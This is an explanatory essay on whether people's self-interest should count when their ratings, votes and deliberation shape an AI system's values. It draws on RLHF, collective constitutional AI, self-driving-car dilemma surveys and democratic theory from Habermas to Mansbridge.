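# Self-interest in deliberation about the values of AI systems

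## What people are asked when their answers set an AI's values

Companies that build AI systems ask people how those systems should behave, and they train the systems on the answers. Some of these people are paid to compare two replies from a chatbot, while others are members of the public who propose rules and vote on them. Many have a stake in the result because they will use the system, compete with it for work, or live among people who use it. Theorists of democracy have long argued over how citizens should treat such stakes when they discuss a public decision. On an older view, citizens should set self-interest aside and reason only about the common good. Jane Mansbridge and eight co-authors revised that view in 2010 to allow self-interest, provided that people state it openly and pursue it fairly. Applying either view to AI requires knowing what developers ask people for and how the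 answers affect a model's behaviour.

### How an answer reaches the model

A large language model is first trained to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. This makes it fluent, but it also learns to reproduce what was harmful or biased in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on human judgments. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is the least harmful. If more than one person rated the same outputs, the developers combine the ratings, for instance by majority. They use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second program that can score any output. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

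Developers commonly base the reward model on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If two outputs have scores r(A) and r(B), the formula gives the probability that a rater picks A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers search for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and the formula does not include raters' reasons for those choices.

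People can also shape an AI's values through written principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two outputs fits a principle better. To get such a list from the public, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, invited about 1,000 US adults to submit statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers kept the statements that found support across different groups of voters and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The instructions did not include people's reasons for their votes. Participants knew that their rules would help train a chatbot.

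### Interests, preferences and judgments

Both routes are forms of elicitation, meaning any procedure that gathers people's views so that developers can use them to train or instruct an AI system. Those views may express self-interest or a public-regarding judgment. Self-interest is what is good for a person, or for a family or group the person speaks for, leaving out concern for others and for ideals. A public-regarding judgment is a person's view of what would be right or good for everyone affected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates the difference with theft, which may be in a person's interest even though they are not entitled to steal.

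A preference is only a ranking. Someone prefers A to B if they would pick A over B for any reason, including self-interest, a moral judgment, a habit or a grudge. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others live, that some preferences are malicious, and that some people may have learned to want little because they have had little. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, add that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. So a record of people's preferences is an uncertain guide even to what is good for them, let alone to what they think is right.

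Groups can also turn many views into one decision in several ways. Aggregation, as in an election, counts or averages people's existing views. In deliberation, people give one another reasons, without threats, force or deceit, and may change their minds. In bargaining, people whose interests conflict trade concessions until each would rather accept the deal than go without one. RLHF is a form of aggregation, because the raters usually never meet and don't have to persuade one another.

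### One answer with two meanings

Suppose a tax adviser works part-time as a rater. The adviser sees that a user has asked a chatbot for help with a tax return, and ticks "the assistant should refuse this". The adviser may be worried about losing clients to free advice from a chatbot, or may have seen bad tax advice hurt people who trusted it and think a refusal would be better for everyone. Nobody can tell from the tick which reason the adviser had.

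More comparisons from the same rater would not show how much self-interest shaped the rater's choices. Suppose s(x) is how well an output x serves the rater, and p(x) is how good the rater thinks it would be for everyone. The rater's overall score might be w·s(x) + (1 − w)·p(x), where w lies between 0 (pure public-regarding judgment) and 1 (pure self-interest). The training data contain only the choices that follow from this score. A wholly selfish rater and a wholly public-spirited one can make identical choices, so nobody can work out w from the data without separate information about s or p.

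Clearer questions might leave raters less room for interpretation. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a developer may have in mind for raters: to extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, to supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or to exercise authority as representatives of the population. Different wordings suit different roles. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the designers' view, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about the public. Actual instructions tend to be vaguer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Anthropic, in early work, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne expects such instructions to yield a "fragmented hodgepodge",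 in which some raters guess at company policy and others apply their own standards. Coyne suggests that the barest instruction, to say which output one prefers, could be an invitation to decide on the public's behalf. A rater could just as reasonably take it as a question about personal convenience, but Coyne does not consider this self-interested reading.

Some answers may reflect neither a rater's interests nor their judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend testing whether raters give the same answer when asked the same question again. This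 would catch people who answer at random, but Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look perfectly reliable. A rater who always answered from self-interest would also pass the test.

Technical accounts of the problem mostly leave out raters' stakes in the outcome. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data "are not neutral" and lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design as sources of variation, but not what a rater stands to gain.

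### The self-driving car surveys

One way to separate the two meanings is to ask the same person both questions. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan did this in six online surveys of US residents, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016). They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone. In the central version, it could either stay on course and hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

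In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to swerve and sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

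The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, in some versions a family member, and then asked what they would buy. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which gives this survey to language models, shows that a question about "the more moral course of action" sits close to one that asks "How likely are you to buy" a car that stays on course. Even with a relative on board, the human participants rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the moral scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming the car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as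 a program for other people's cars, but 33 as something to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, where everyone would do better if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Law is the usual remedy, but participants disliked it. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the law did not require it to minimise casualties and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off a safer technology.

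A car trained on participants' answers about what is moral would behave differently from one trained on their answers about what they would buy, even if every participant answered honestly. The developer of either car could claim to have followed people's preferences.

The size and cause of the gap are less settled. The dilemmas were hypothetical, the sample was not representative, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion on such a new question may shift. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the scenarios put people only in the passenger's seat, although anyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested this objection in *Autonomous Vehicles*. In their first experiment, 300 people rated the two kinds of car and split an imaginary £50,000 between them. Some scenarios said that the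 person could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. When the scenarios mentioned both positions, the conflict between moral judgment and purchase disappeared. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign of impartiality, but self-interest explains it about as well for participants who pictured themselves in the scene, since someone who may be a pedestrian has a selfish reason to want cars that spare pedestrians.

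Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China and found a narrower gap between the cars they would design and the cars they would buy. About 56% would design a car that sacrifices the few to save the many, and 44% would buy one. Only 42% would buy a car that always put its owner first, so the survey reproduced the earlier drop from designing to buying but not the preference for self-protective cars.

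Asking people what an AI "should" do may not be enough to draw out answers that put the public interest first. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked every participant how a self-driving car should act, and randomly assigned each one the imaginary role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. These roles were enough to shift people's answers in a 15-minute online task. In the first experiment, with 325 people, "pedestrians" were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger and "passengers" the least, however many lives were at stake. A repeat with 365 people found the same pattern, although even most "passengers" in the repeat would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

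People can also pursue public-regarding aims without being asked to. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The stakes were small, between $1 and $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. Players who knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers changed how they played to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. The researchers had to vary whether players could benefit because a rejected offer alone could come from a player who wants better offers or from one who wants fair offers for everybody.

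### The illustrator, the shop owner and the teacher

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI assistant that makes pictures from written descriptions, and it convenes a panel to decide how readily the assistant may imitate a living artist's style. One member is an illustrator who lives on commissions. Another owns a shop and wants cheap images for signs and packaging. A third is a retired teacher with no stake. The company asks whether the assistant should refuse when a user requests a picture in the style of a named living artist. The illustrator and the teacher say yes, and the shop owner says no.

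The illustrator may mean that every imitation loses them a commission, or that nobody should copy a living artist's style without consent. Quite possibly they mean both and could not say how much each matters. The shop owner may be unable to afford an illustrator, or may believe that artists have always borrowed styles from one another and that nobody owns them. The teacher gains nothing either way, but also knows the least about what commissions pay and what small shops spend. If the company set aside the illustrator's vote as self-interested, it would have to set aside the shop owner's too, and the teacher would decide alone.

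The company could ignore interests, count the votes and train the assistant to refuse. Ordinary RLHF does much the same, and the result depends on who is on the panel, so two more shop owners would have reversed it. Or the company could try to remove interests, by choosing only people like the teacher, by telling members to answer for everyone, or by having them reason as if they did not know which of the three they were. It could instead treat interests as information. The illustrator would tell the others what imitation has done to commissions, the shop owner would tell them what pictures cost, and all three would judge what rule is best for everyone affected. Finally, it could treat the illustrator and the shop owner as parties to a negotiation and seek terms both can accept. They might agree that the assistant will imitate only artists who have given permission, and that those artists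 receive a fee for each picture. The shop owner would pay more than under free imitation and the illustrator would face more competition than under a ban, but neither could have proposed this rule by answering yes or no.

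## The ideal of arguing only from the common good

Before its panel votes, the company with the image assistant could ask the members to discuss the rule and give only reasons that concern everyone affected. The illustrator could then mention lost commissions only by explaining why they matter to other people too. This older view of deliberation, known as the classic ideal, also rules out bargaining. The common good can mean the interests that a community's members share or the facilities that serve those interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under *The Common Good*, gives roads, courts, clean air and national defence as examples.

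### What participants have to leave out

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas traced the history of this ideal in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). He described eighteenth-century coffeehouses and similar places where private citizens debated public questions and, at least in principle, only the better argument counted. Such debate was supposed to produce a consensus on what was "practically necessary in the interest of all", so that laws would express reason rather than anyone's will. Habermas thought this ended when a larger public brought its conflicts into politics and laws came to reflect a "compromise between competing private interests". Even wage agreements between unions and employers dismayed him, because the parties had reached them by bargaining.

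Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, quotes these passages and finds the same contrast in other European writers. The legal theorist Carl Schmitt held that discussion requires "freedom from selfish interests", and Hannah Arendt compared voters who press their private interests on representatives to blackmailers. Habermas later accepted that people also compete for advantage in politics, but on Mansbridge's reading he never called the results legitimate. In Habermas's history, the coffeehouse debaters could trust one another partly because they shared a class interest, so their consensus may have owed as much to the absence of other classes as to the quality of their arguments.

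The American political theorist Benjamin Barber applied the ideal to how people word their claims. In *Strong Democracy* (1984), he asks citizens to replace "I want" with "it will be good for us", and not every want can be restated this way. The shop owner's "I want free pictures" becomes "free pictures will be good for us", which the shop owner would have to defend to an illustrator who is one of "us".

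Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, explains why a want that is unobjectionable in a shop may be objectionable in politics. A shopper's options differ only in how they affect the shopper, so nobody else has grounds to complain. Political choices also affect other people, who may fairly object if a choice rests on, for example, spite. Elster therefore thinks that politics should work like a forum, where people argue in public, rather than a market, where they register private preferences. By this test, someone who picks the better of two chatbot replies for their own use is shopping, but once a developer trains a model on that choice, it affects everyone who uses the model.

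The American philosopher John Rawls drew the line in a different place with the idea of public reason. *Public Reason*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as the requirement that rules be justifiable to everyone over whom they claim authority. According to Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, citizens who face fundamental political questions should think as if they were legislators and offer reasons that they could expect other free and equal citizens to accept. Group advantage fails this test, but so does an argument that rests only on a religion, however unselfish it is. Rawls lets people bring in their religious beliefs if they supply public reasons in due course. He also confines the requirement to constitutional essentials and basic justice, which leaves out a good deal of ordinary legislation. (His better-known veil of ignorance takes away people's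 knowledge of their interests, where public reason only restrains how they argue.)

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson are more permissive. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, they ask for reasons that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. But they accept bargaining among groups, as long as someone justifies its use at some point in a deliberation.

### Whether "it benefits me" is a reason

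The American philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the main argument for excluding self-interest from deliberation. His *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) describes an ideal procedure in which free and equal participants give reasons for their proposals and aim at consensus.

1. A collective decision binds everyone, including the people who opposed it.
2. It is legitimate to bind free and equal people only if they could accept the reasons for the decision.
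3. The fact that a decision benefits one person is not a reason that the others could be expected to accept.
4. So nobody can justify a collective decision by saying "it benefits me".

People may propose something simply because they prefer it. But as Cohen writes in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, others "cannot be expected to regard my preferences as sufficient reason" for agreeing.

A critic can reply that a reason may have weight without being "sufficient". The fact that a rule would ruin the illustrator doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one, but it surely matters to anyone who wants to be fair. Suppose two rules were equally good in every other respect, but only one would deprive the illustrator of a living. The illustrator's interest would give the shop owner and the teacher a reason to choose the other rule. Cohen's argument establishes only that self-interest cannot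 justify a decision by itself.

Cohen and Joel Rogers, in a 2003 essay, handle this by separating information from justification. They allow people to state their own interests because a good reason for a policy may be that it accommodates everyone's interests fairly or helps those in greatest need. Nobody can tell whether it does so without knowing what those interests are. But they deny that "this policy is in my interest" is itself a reason to adopt the policy. In the illustrator's case, they could say that the reason is a principle, such as that nobody should lose a living so that others can save a little money, and that the illustrator's lost living is the fact that makes the principle relevant. Mansbridge replies that if everyone affected said that the same policy was in their interest, they would need no further justification.

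Cohen and Rogers allow much of what Habermas and Barber wanted to exclude. Participants may discuss their own interests at any length, provided that they base their arguments on something else.

### Claims that nobody can defend in public

Self-interest may do less damage when people have to argue publicly for what they want. Elster observes that speakers in a public debate cannot argue that a proposal should win just because it is good for them. They have to connect it to the common good. They never make some proposals because they can find no such connection, and they have to amend others until the public argument fits. The decision can therefore improve even if no one becomes less selfish.

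In later work Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". It works partly because hypocrites have to be consistent. If the illustrator argues that the assistant should have a living artist's consent, the illustrator will find it awkward to object when a rival artist consents and undercuts everyone else.

Robert Goodin's "Laundering preferences", which appeared in the same 1986 volume as Elster's essay, addresses the worry that whoever decides which preferences to filter out could abuse that power. Goodin's answer, as Elster reports it, is that people can censor themselves.

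An audience does seem to affect what politicians say, but it may discourage open bargaining without making anyone more considerate. Elster studied constituent assemblies, which write constitutions, and found more bargaining behind closed doors than in open session. Jürg Steiner and colleagues coded legislative debates in four countries and found that legislators also expressed more respect for other people's claims behind closed doors. Mansbridge, who reports both findings, suspects that the bargaining helped to produce the respect.

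Counting only public reasons also rewards insincerity, because it favors whoever is best at making a private claim sound public. A software company that wants free use of artists' styles can hire people to write about access to creativity, while an illustrator who truthfully says "I can't pay my rent" has broken the rules. Listeners also can't question an interest that nobody has admitted to.

Gutmann and Thompson are less troubled by bad motives, because people can check a reason whether or not the speaker believes it. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* gives the example of the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. Before the invasion, supporters and opponents of the war each suspected that the other side's reasons were rationalisations. But President Bush's administration had argued in public that Iraq had or could soon have weapons of mass destruction, which gave critics a definite claim to dispute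 afterwards. This is a fair argument when the reason is a factual claim, although in this case the checking came too late to stop the war. The argument is weaker when the speaker appeals to a value such as creativity, and it doesn't help with a rater who compares chatbot replies alone.

### Whether speaking for everyone changes what people want

A more hopeful argument is that people who keep speaking for the common good come to care about it. Elster separates the two premises this argument needs. The first is that public debate obliges people to talk as if they cared about everyone. The second, which he calls psychological and not conceptual, is that people can't keep up such talk indefinitely without being moved by it. He compares this to Pascal's view that people who act as though they believe in God will end up believing. If both premises hold, discussion changes people's preferences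 before anyone counts them.

The change could matter most for people who have no vote. In Elster's example, when living voters each look after themselves, a vote can stop them from dumping garbage in one another's backyards but not from leaving it to future generations. Voters who had come to care about the common good would take those generations into account. For the image panel, the equivalent might be children who would like to become illustrators.

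John Stuart Mill expected public discussion to broaden a citizen's view, because he would have "to weigh interests not his own". Thompson and Gutmann quote the passage in *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 3*, but they expect less. They don't think deliberation will suddenly turn self-centred people into public-spirited ones, and they say much depends on how well informed, equal and open-minded the participants are. They claim only that most people will take a broader view when decisions depend on moral argument than when they depend on power.

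Elster, who is largely sympathetic to the ideal, gives a good reason to doubt even this. There are usually several ways to serve the common good, and each brings some group an extra benefit. Members of that group may come to believe that the way that benefits them is the only one. He cites the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration, without accusing their supporters of lying. Social scientists disagree so much about how societies work that people can pick a theory that justifies whatever they stand to gain from. So someone who has to praise the common good, and would like to mean it, may find it easier to change their beliefs than their wants. The shop owner might leave the discussion sincerely convinced that free imitation is good for art, while still wanting exactly what they wanted before.

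Discussion can also do harm if only some people really become less selfish. Suppose the illustrator comes to see the shop owner's difficulties and stops pressing for a ban, while the shop owner concedes nothing. The panel may adopt a more one-sided rule than if both had argued for their own interests. Elster warns that in such cases a little discussion can be worse than none. Experiments can test how often discussion makes people less selfish.

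### Condorcet's theorem and the question voters answer

Some defenders of the ideal treat voting as a way to find the right answer. Rousseau held that citizens in an assembly should vote on what the general will is, not on what they would like for themselves. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem on how well such a vote could work. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters judge independently, each with the same chance, above one half, of being right. In a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties), the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

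Take three voters who are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. For 101 voters, the same calculation adds up the probabilities of every result in which at least 51 are right:

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

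Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. A group of people who are each only slightly better than a coin toss at judging what is best for everyone can be right about 98% of the time.

The result depends on all of them answering that question. Suppose instead that each voter reports what is best for themselves, and that a rule would save 60 of them a few dollars a year and put the other 41 out of work. The rule wins by 60 votes to 41, however well people understand their own interests. The vote shows only which option suits more people. Asking ten thousand people would make that answer more reliable, but it would not help anyone learn what is best for all.

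A fairly small self-interested group can cause the worse option to win. If 10 of the 101 vote for the worse option because it suits them, and the other 91 judge what is best for all, the majority is right about 81% of the time. With 20 such voters this falls to about a third, and with 30 to about 3%. A developer who collects votes on how an AI should behave can't tell which of these figures applies without knowing whether each person judged what suits them or what is best for all.

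The effect of self-interested voting depends on whether the self-interested voters want the same thing. If 20 people vote from self-interest and split evenly, their votes cancel out, and the majority is right about 97% of the time. Elster similarly says that selfish errors may partly cancel out, but that shared errors a group reaches through discussion do not. This is a difficulty for the classic ideal, which prescribes discussion. Condorcet's theorem requires independent judgments, and people may no longer have them after persuading one another.

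Excluding interests could also make voters worse judges. Someone who has never heard how a rule would harm illustrators may be wrong more often than right about whether it is best for everyone. If each of the 101 voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

The most serious difficulty is that there may be no correct answer. Elster concedes that people may have legitimate disagreements about the common good that cannot be resolved. Two people could know exactly what every illustrator would lose and every shop would save, and still disagree about whether the savings were worth the losses. The accuracy argument works best on questions where voters can be right or wrong, such as whether a rule would reduce the number of working illustrators.

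### What the illustrator may say

"I lose a commission every time someone uses the assistant to imitate me" is a plain statement of self-interest. Under Barber's rule, the illustrator would have to recast it or drop it. Cohen and Rogers would let the illustrator say it, since the others need to know who would lose income from imitation, but they wouldn't accept it as a reason for the assistant to refuse. The illustrator would have to give another reason, perhaps that people who live by a skill should have a say in how others copy it, or that fewer people will learn to draw if nobody can earn a living from it. The others could then challenge that reason, for example by asking why human artists may borrow styles if the assistant may not, or whether any evidence shows that fewer people are learning to draw.

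"I'll accept imitation if I get a fee" is an offer, which Habermas would have counted as haggling in his early work. Gutmann and Thompson could accept it if the panel had first found good reason to settle the matter by bargaining. None of these writers would count it as deliberation if someone threatened to organise a boycott unless the others gave way. If the illustrator objected to machine-made pictures on religious grounds, the problem would be different from self-interest. Rawls would want a public reason as well, but only if the rule raised a fundamental political question, which a rule about artistic style probably does not.

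The ideal is harder on some panel members than on others. The retired teacher can speak freely, while the illustrator, who knows far more about commissions, has to restate personal concerns in terms of the common good. If the members followed the strict version, they could settle the rule without learning how much work illustrators had lost.

Common-good reasons also can't settle everything the panel has to decide. Suppose the members agree that artists who let the assistant imitate them should be paid, as a matter of fairness. Fairness may rule out a fee of almost nothing, and concern for users may rule out a fee so high that nobody pays it. Within the wide range that remains, a higher fee benefits the illustrator at the shop owner's expense, and neither can point to a figure that is best for everyone.

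## The case for letting self-interest in, as information and as a reason

In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) break with the classic ideal on questions where people's interests conflict, such as the right fee for imitating an artist's style. They argue that people should say what they stand to gain or lose, and may press for their own advantage as long as they do so fairly. Under this revised ideal, the illustrator may cite a need for money as a reason for a higher fee.

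The co-authors write that theorists had traditionally defined deliberative democracy "in opposition to self-interest", but those theorists differed a good deal in how much self-interest they excluded. Steiner (2012) points out in *Common good and self-interest in deliberative justification* that Habermas came to accept that people may voice their interests if they justify them from a broader point of view. Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin are stricter and want citizens to ask what is good for the country. They treat "What's good for me?" as a question for consumers. They say the two questions may have the same answer, but that a good citizen doesn't assume so.

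The revised ideal combines two claims. The weaker is that when people state their self-interest, they give others information needed to judge the common good. The stronger is that where the common good consists of the goods of individuals, a person's interest is itself a reason for a decision. Cohen and Rogers accept the weaker claim but reject the stronger, so evidence for the weaker does not settle their disagreement with Mansbridge.

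### Who loses when everyone says "we"

Mansbridge came to the question partly through feminism. Mansbridge's 1990 essay on feminism and democracy in *The American Prospect* describes feminist writers who admired women's readiness to turn "I" into "we" and proposed it as a model for political discussion. These writers held that women usually learn from childhood to identify their own good with that of their husbands and children. Mansbridge also drew on a more suspicious strand of feminism and warned that the shift from "I" to "we" can conceal control. A wife who has learned to see her husband's promotion as the family's good may say "we should move" and mean it, without having asked what she would lose by moving.

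The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued similarly in 1996 that if people in public debate have to set aside their particular experiences and interests for the sake of unity, the most privileged will probably define the common good. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries in which men and people of higher status talked more than their share. Sanders proposed letting people give testimony, an account of their own situation that they need not connect to any shared aim. Neither Young nor Sanders was mainly defending self-interest, since a story about discrimination is usually a complaint of injustice. But both thought that requiring everyone to speak for the whole group would silence some members more than others.

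Mansbridge, in *Practice–Thought–Practice* (2003), turned this into a defence of self-interest. People who are allowed to speak about their own interests can divide scarce things more justly, work out what they want, and make others understand and respect what they need. They can also discover that what everybody calls the common good mostly benefits a dominant group. In a later example, Mansbridge imagines workers who believe they share their employer's interests until a discussion with the employer brings out facts that show otherwise. They could not discover this if they thought it improper to consider their own interests separately from the firm's.

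In *Practice–Thought–Practice*, Mansbridge accepts that people should argue mostly in terms of what is good for the whole group, and expects those arguments to usually carry the most weight. Self-interest matters most when people have no such arguments left or when somebody is using them to hide a conflict.

### A frightened professor and a couple with two job offers

In March 1965, faculty members at the University of Michigan who opposed the Vietnam War planned to cancel their classes for a day in protest. State politicians and the university's president condemned the plan, and the group met to reconsider it. Mansbridge and colleagues write that a young professor at the meeting admitted to being frightened, and that this helped the group settle on a different kind of protest. They would teach their classes as usual, then hold lectures and debates about the war through the night, which they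 called a teach-in. About 3,000 people came, and other universities soon copied it.

The professor feared a strike out of self-interest, because it could damage a young academic's career. Under Barber's rule the professor would have had to say something like "a strike will be bad for the movement", which might not have been true and would have told the others less. Because the professor admitted the fear plainly, the group could look for a way to protest without asking its most vulnerable members to risk their jobs.

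This supports the weaker claim, because a statement of self-interest led people with a common aim to a better way of pursuing it. It does not show that the professor's interest justified the decision, since the others could have chosen the teach-in just because it was the more effective protest. It is also a single episode that ended well, and the politicians' hostility might have pushed the group towards a new plan anyway.

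The couple is a harder case. One partner has a good job offer in Chicago and the other in Boston. If one city would be better for both of them in the long run, Mansbridge says, they should give that great weight. But there may be no such city. If the partners think it selfish to mention their own careers, they will argue about something they feel free to mention, such as what is good for the children. They will then disagree about schools with an intensity neither can explain, and whoever gives up a job will get no compensation and perhaps no acknowledgement. If they can both say what they would lose, they might move to Boston and agree that the partner who gave up Chicago will have first say in the next decision.

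Here self-interest does more than help two people find the option that is best for both. They may know everything about the two cities and still have to decide which of them will bear the loss, so what each would lose is part of what they are deciding about. Both can regard the arrangement as fair, although each would have preferred to take the job on offer and owe the other a favour. The couple's example therefore supports the stronger claim in a way that the teach-in does not.

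The partners in this example, though, expect to be together for years, so they can trade one decision against another. Mansbridge extends the argument to a university department whose members must decide which subfield gets a new post. If no choice is clearly best for the department, they can give the post to one subfield and promise the next to another. Members of a panel on AI pictures may meet only once, so a promise about next time would be worth little to them. They would need to write any compensation into the rule itself, such as a fee for each picture.

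### Sixty small gains and forty large losses

People's stated interests can show how much a rule would help or harm each of them, while a vote count shows only how many people are for or against it. Suppose a rule benefits 60 people by one unit each and harms 40 others by five units each. The gains add up to 60 units and the losses to 200, so the rule does a net harm of 140 units. If everyone votes in their own interest, it still passes by 60 votes to 40.

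A discussion in which nobody may say "this hurts me" can lead to the same mistake, even if all 100 people sincerely want what is best for everyone, because they will have to guess at the losses. The rule's gains and losses would cancel out if each of the 40 losers lost 1.5 units. Participants who guess that each loses about one unit will calculate a net gain of 20 and approve the rule, and the 40 people who know that their losses are larger may not correct them.

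If they may speak, the rule fails by 51 votes to 49 only if 11 of the other 60 change sides and vote against a small benefit to themselves. If all 60 still vote for what suits them, the rule will pass even though they know about the harm. The weaker claim therefore gives people a reason to talk about their interests, but it still depends on them deciding with everyone in mind. Cohen and Rogers could accept all of this.

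It also matters how many of the losers speak. Suppose the listeners count only the losses they hear about. Twelve speakers would report 60 units of loss, which just cancels the gains, so 13 must speak for the rule to look harmful. The listeners will still reach the right conclusion if the other 27 stay silent, but if 32 do, they will hear of only 40 units of loss and think the rule does good. Sanders's worry about who does the talking applies here too, because permission to mention self-interest helps the people who use it, and the most confident speakers may not be the ones with the most to lose.

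Listeners may also discount what the losers say. *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation* starts from models in which people who hear an argument ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them. It predicts that the same argument will have less influence when it comes from someone whose interests put them in the minority. A laboratory experiment and a field experiment supported this. In the example, the 40 people who know most about the harm are the minority, so the other 60 may give their testimony less weight than it deserves. The same could happen to an illustrator on a panel where most people want cheap pictures.

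Listeners have reason for some caution, because statements of self-interest are useful only if they are roughly true, and people with something at stake have a reason to exaggerate. If each of the 40 stood to lose one unit but claimed five, the group would reject a rule with a net benefit of 20.

Conflicting interests may sometimes make a discussion more informative. Groups often dwell on facts that every member already knows and neglect facts that only one member knows, which psychologists call the common knowledge effect. In *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, Myers (2018) did not find this effect in two group-discussion experiments where participants' interests partly conflicted. Myers suggests that the conflict may have kept people from relying too much on shared facts. That would support the claim that self-interest can bring useful information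 into deliberation, but two experiments that found no effect are weak evidence for this explanation.

Silence about self-interest can do harm even when nobody's interests conflict. In what the management writer Jerry Harvey called the Abilene paradox, a family agrees to a long, hot drive to Abilene, Texas, because each member thinks the others want to go, when none of them do. Suppose four people would each lose one unit by going, and each believes that the other three would gain two. Each expects a total gain of 5 (3 × 2 − 1), but the real result is a loss of 4. All four are being considerate, and they would stay home if one of them said they didn't want to go. Mansbridge uses the paradox to argue that people need to be aware of their own interests to deliberate well.

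### When a benefit to one person is itself a reason

People's own interests are often part of the common good they are deliberating about. Whether a rule allowing free imitation of artists' styles is good for everyone depends partly on how illustrators fare, because they are among the people it affects. If an illustrator loses a living, that loss itself makes the rule worse, whether or not it is also evidence of some separate harm to the community. In a trial, by contrast, a witness's statement can help the jury decide whether a defendant is guilty, but the witness's interests have no bearing on what the defendant did.

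This idea is behind the stronger claim. Suppose the common good is simply the total of what is good for each person:

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Anything that raises g₁ and leaves the other terms unchanged raises G. This is true whether G is a sum or any other measure of the common good that improves when one person gains and nobody loses. Mansbridge calls such a good "aggregate or composite", as opposed to a unitary good on whose substance everyone can agree. The department that gives a post to one subfield and promises the next to another produces a composite good, made up of what each subfield gets.

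A case where one person gains and nobody else is affected tests the claim better than Mansbridge's argument from unanimity, in which everyone says that the same policy is in their interest. Cohen and Rogers could reply to Mansbridge that the policy is justified because it is good for all, and that no single member's statement would have been enough. Suppose instead that the assistant could add a link to an artist's website whenever it used that artist's style, without making anyone worse off. If the illustrator said "that would help me", this would seem a perfectly good reason to add the link, and anyone who objected would owe the illustrator an explanation.

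Cohen and Rogers could again answer that the reason is a principle and the illustrator has only supplied a fact. But people could say this about almost any reason. "It would prevent accidents" also needs a principle, that accidents are bad, and nobody concludes that this fact is merely information. If facts about accidents can be reasons, so can facts about whether an illustrator can pay the rent.

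This makes a person's interest one reason among others, which Cohen's argument already allowed. In the example of the 60 and the 40, all 100 people have such a reason. The 40 have stronger reasons than the 60, and the group still has to weigh them.

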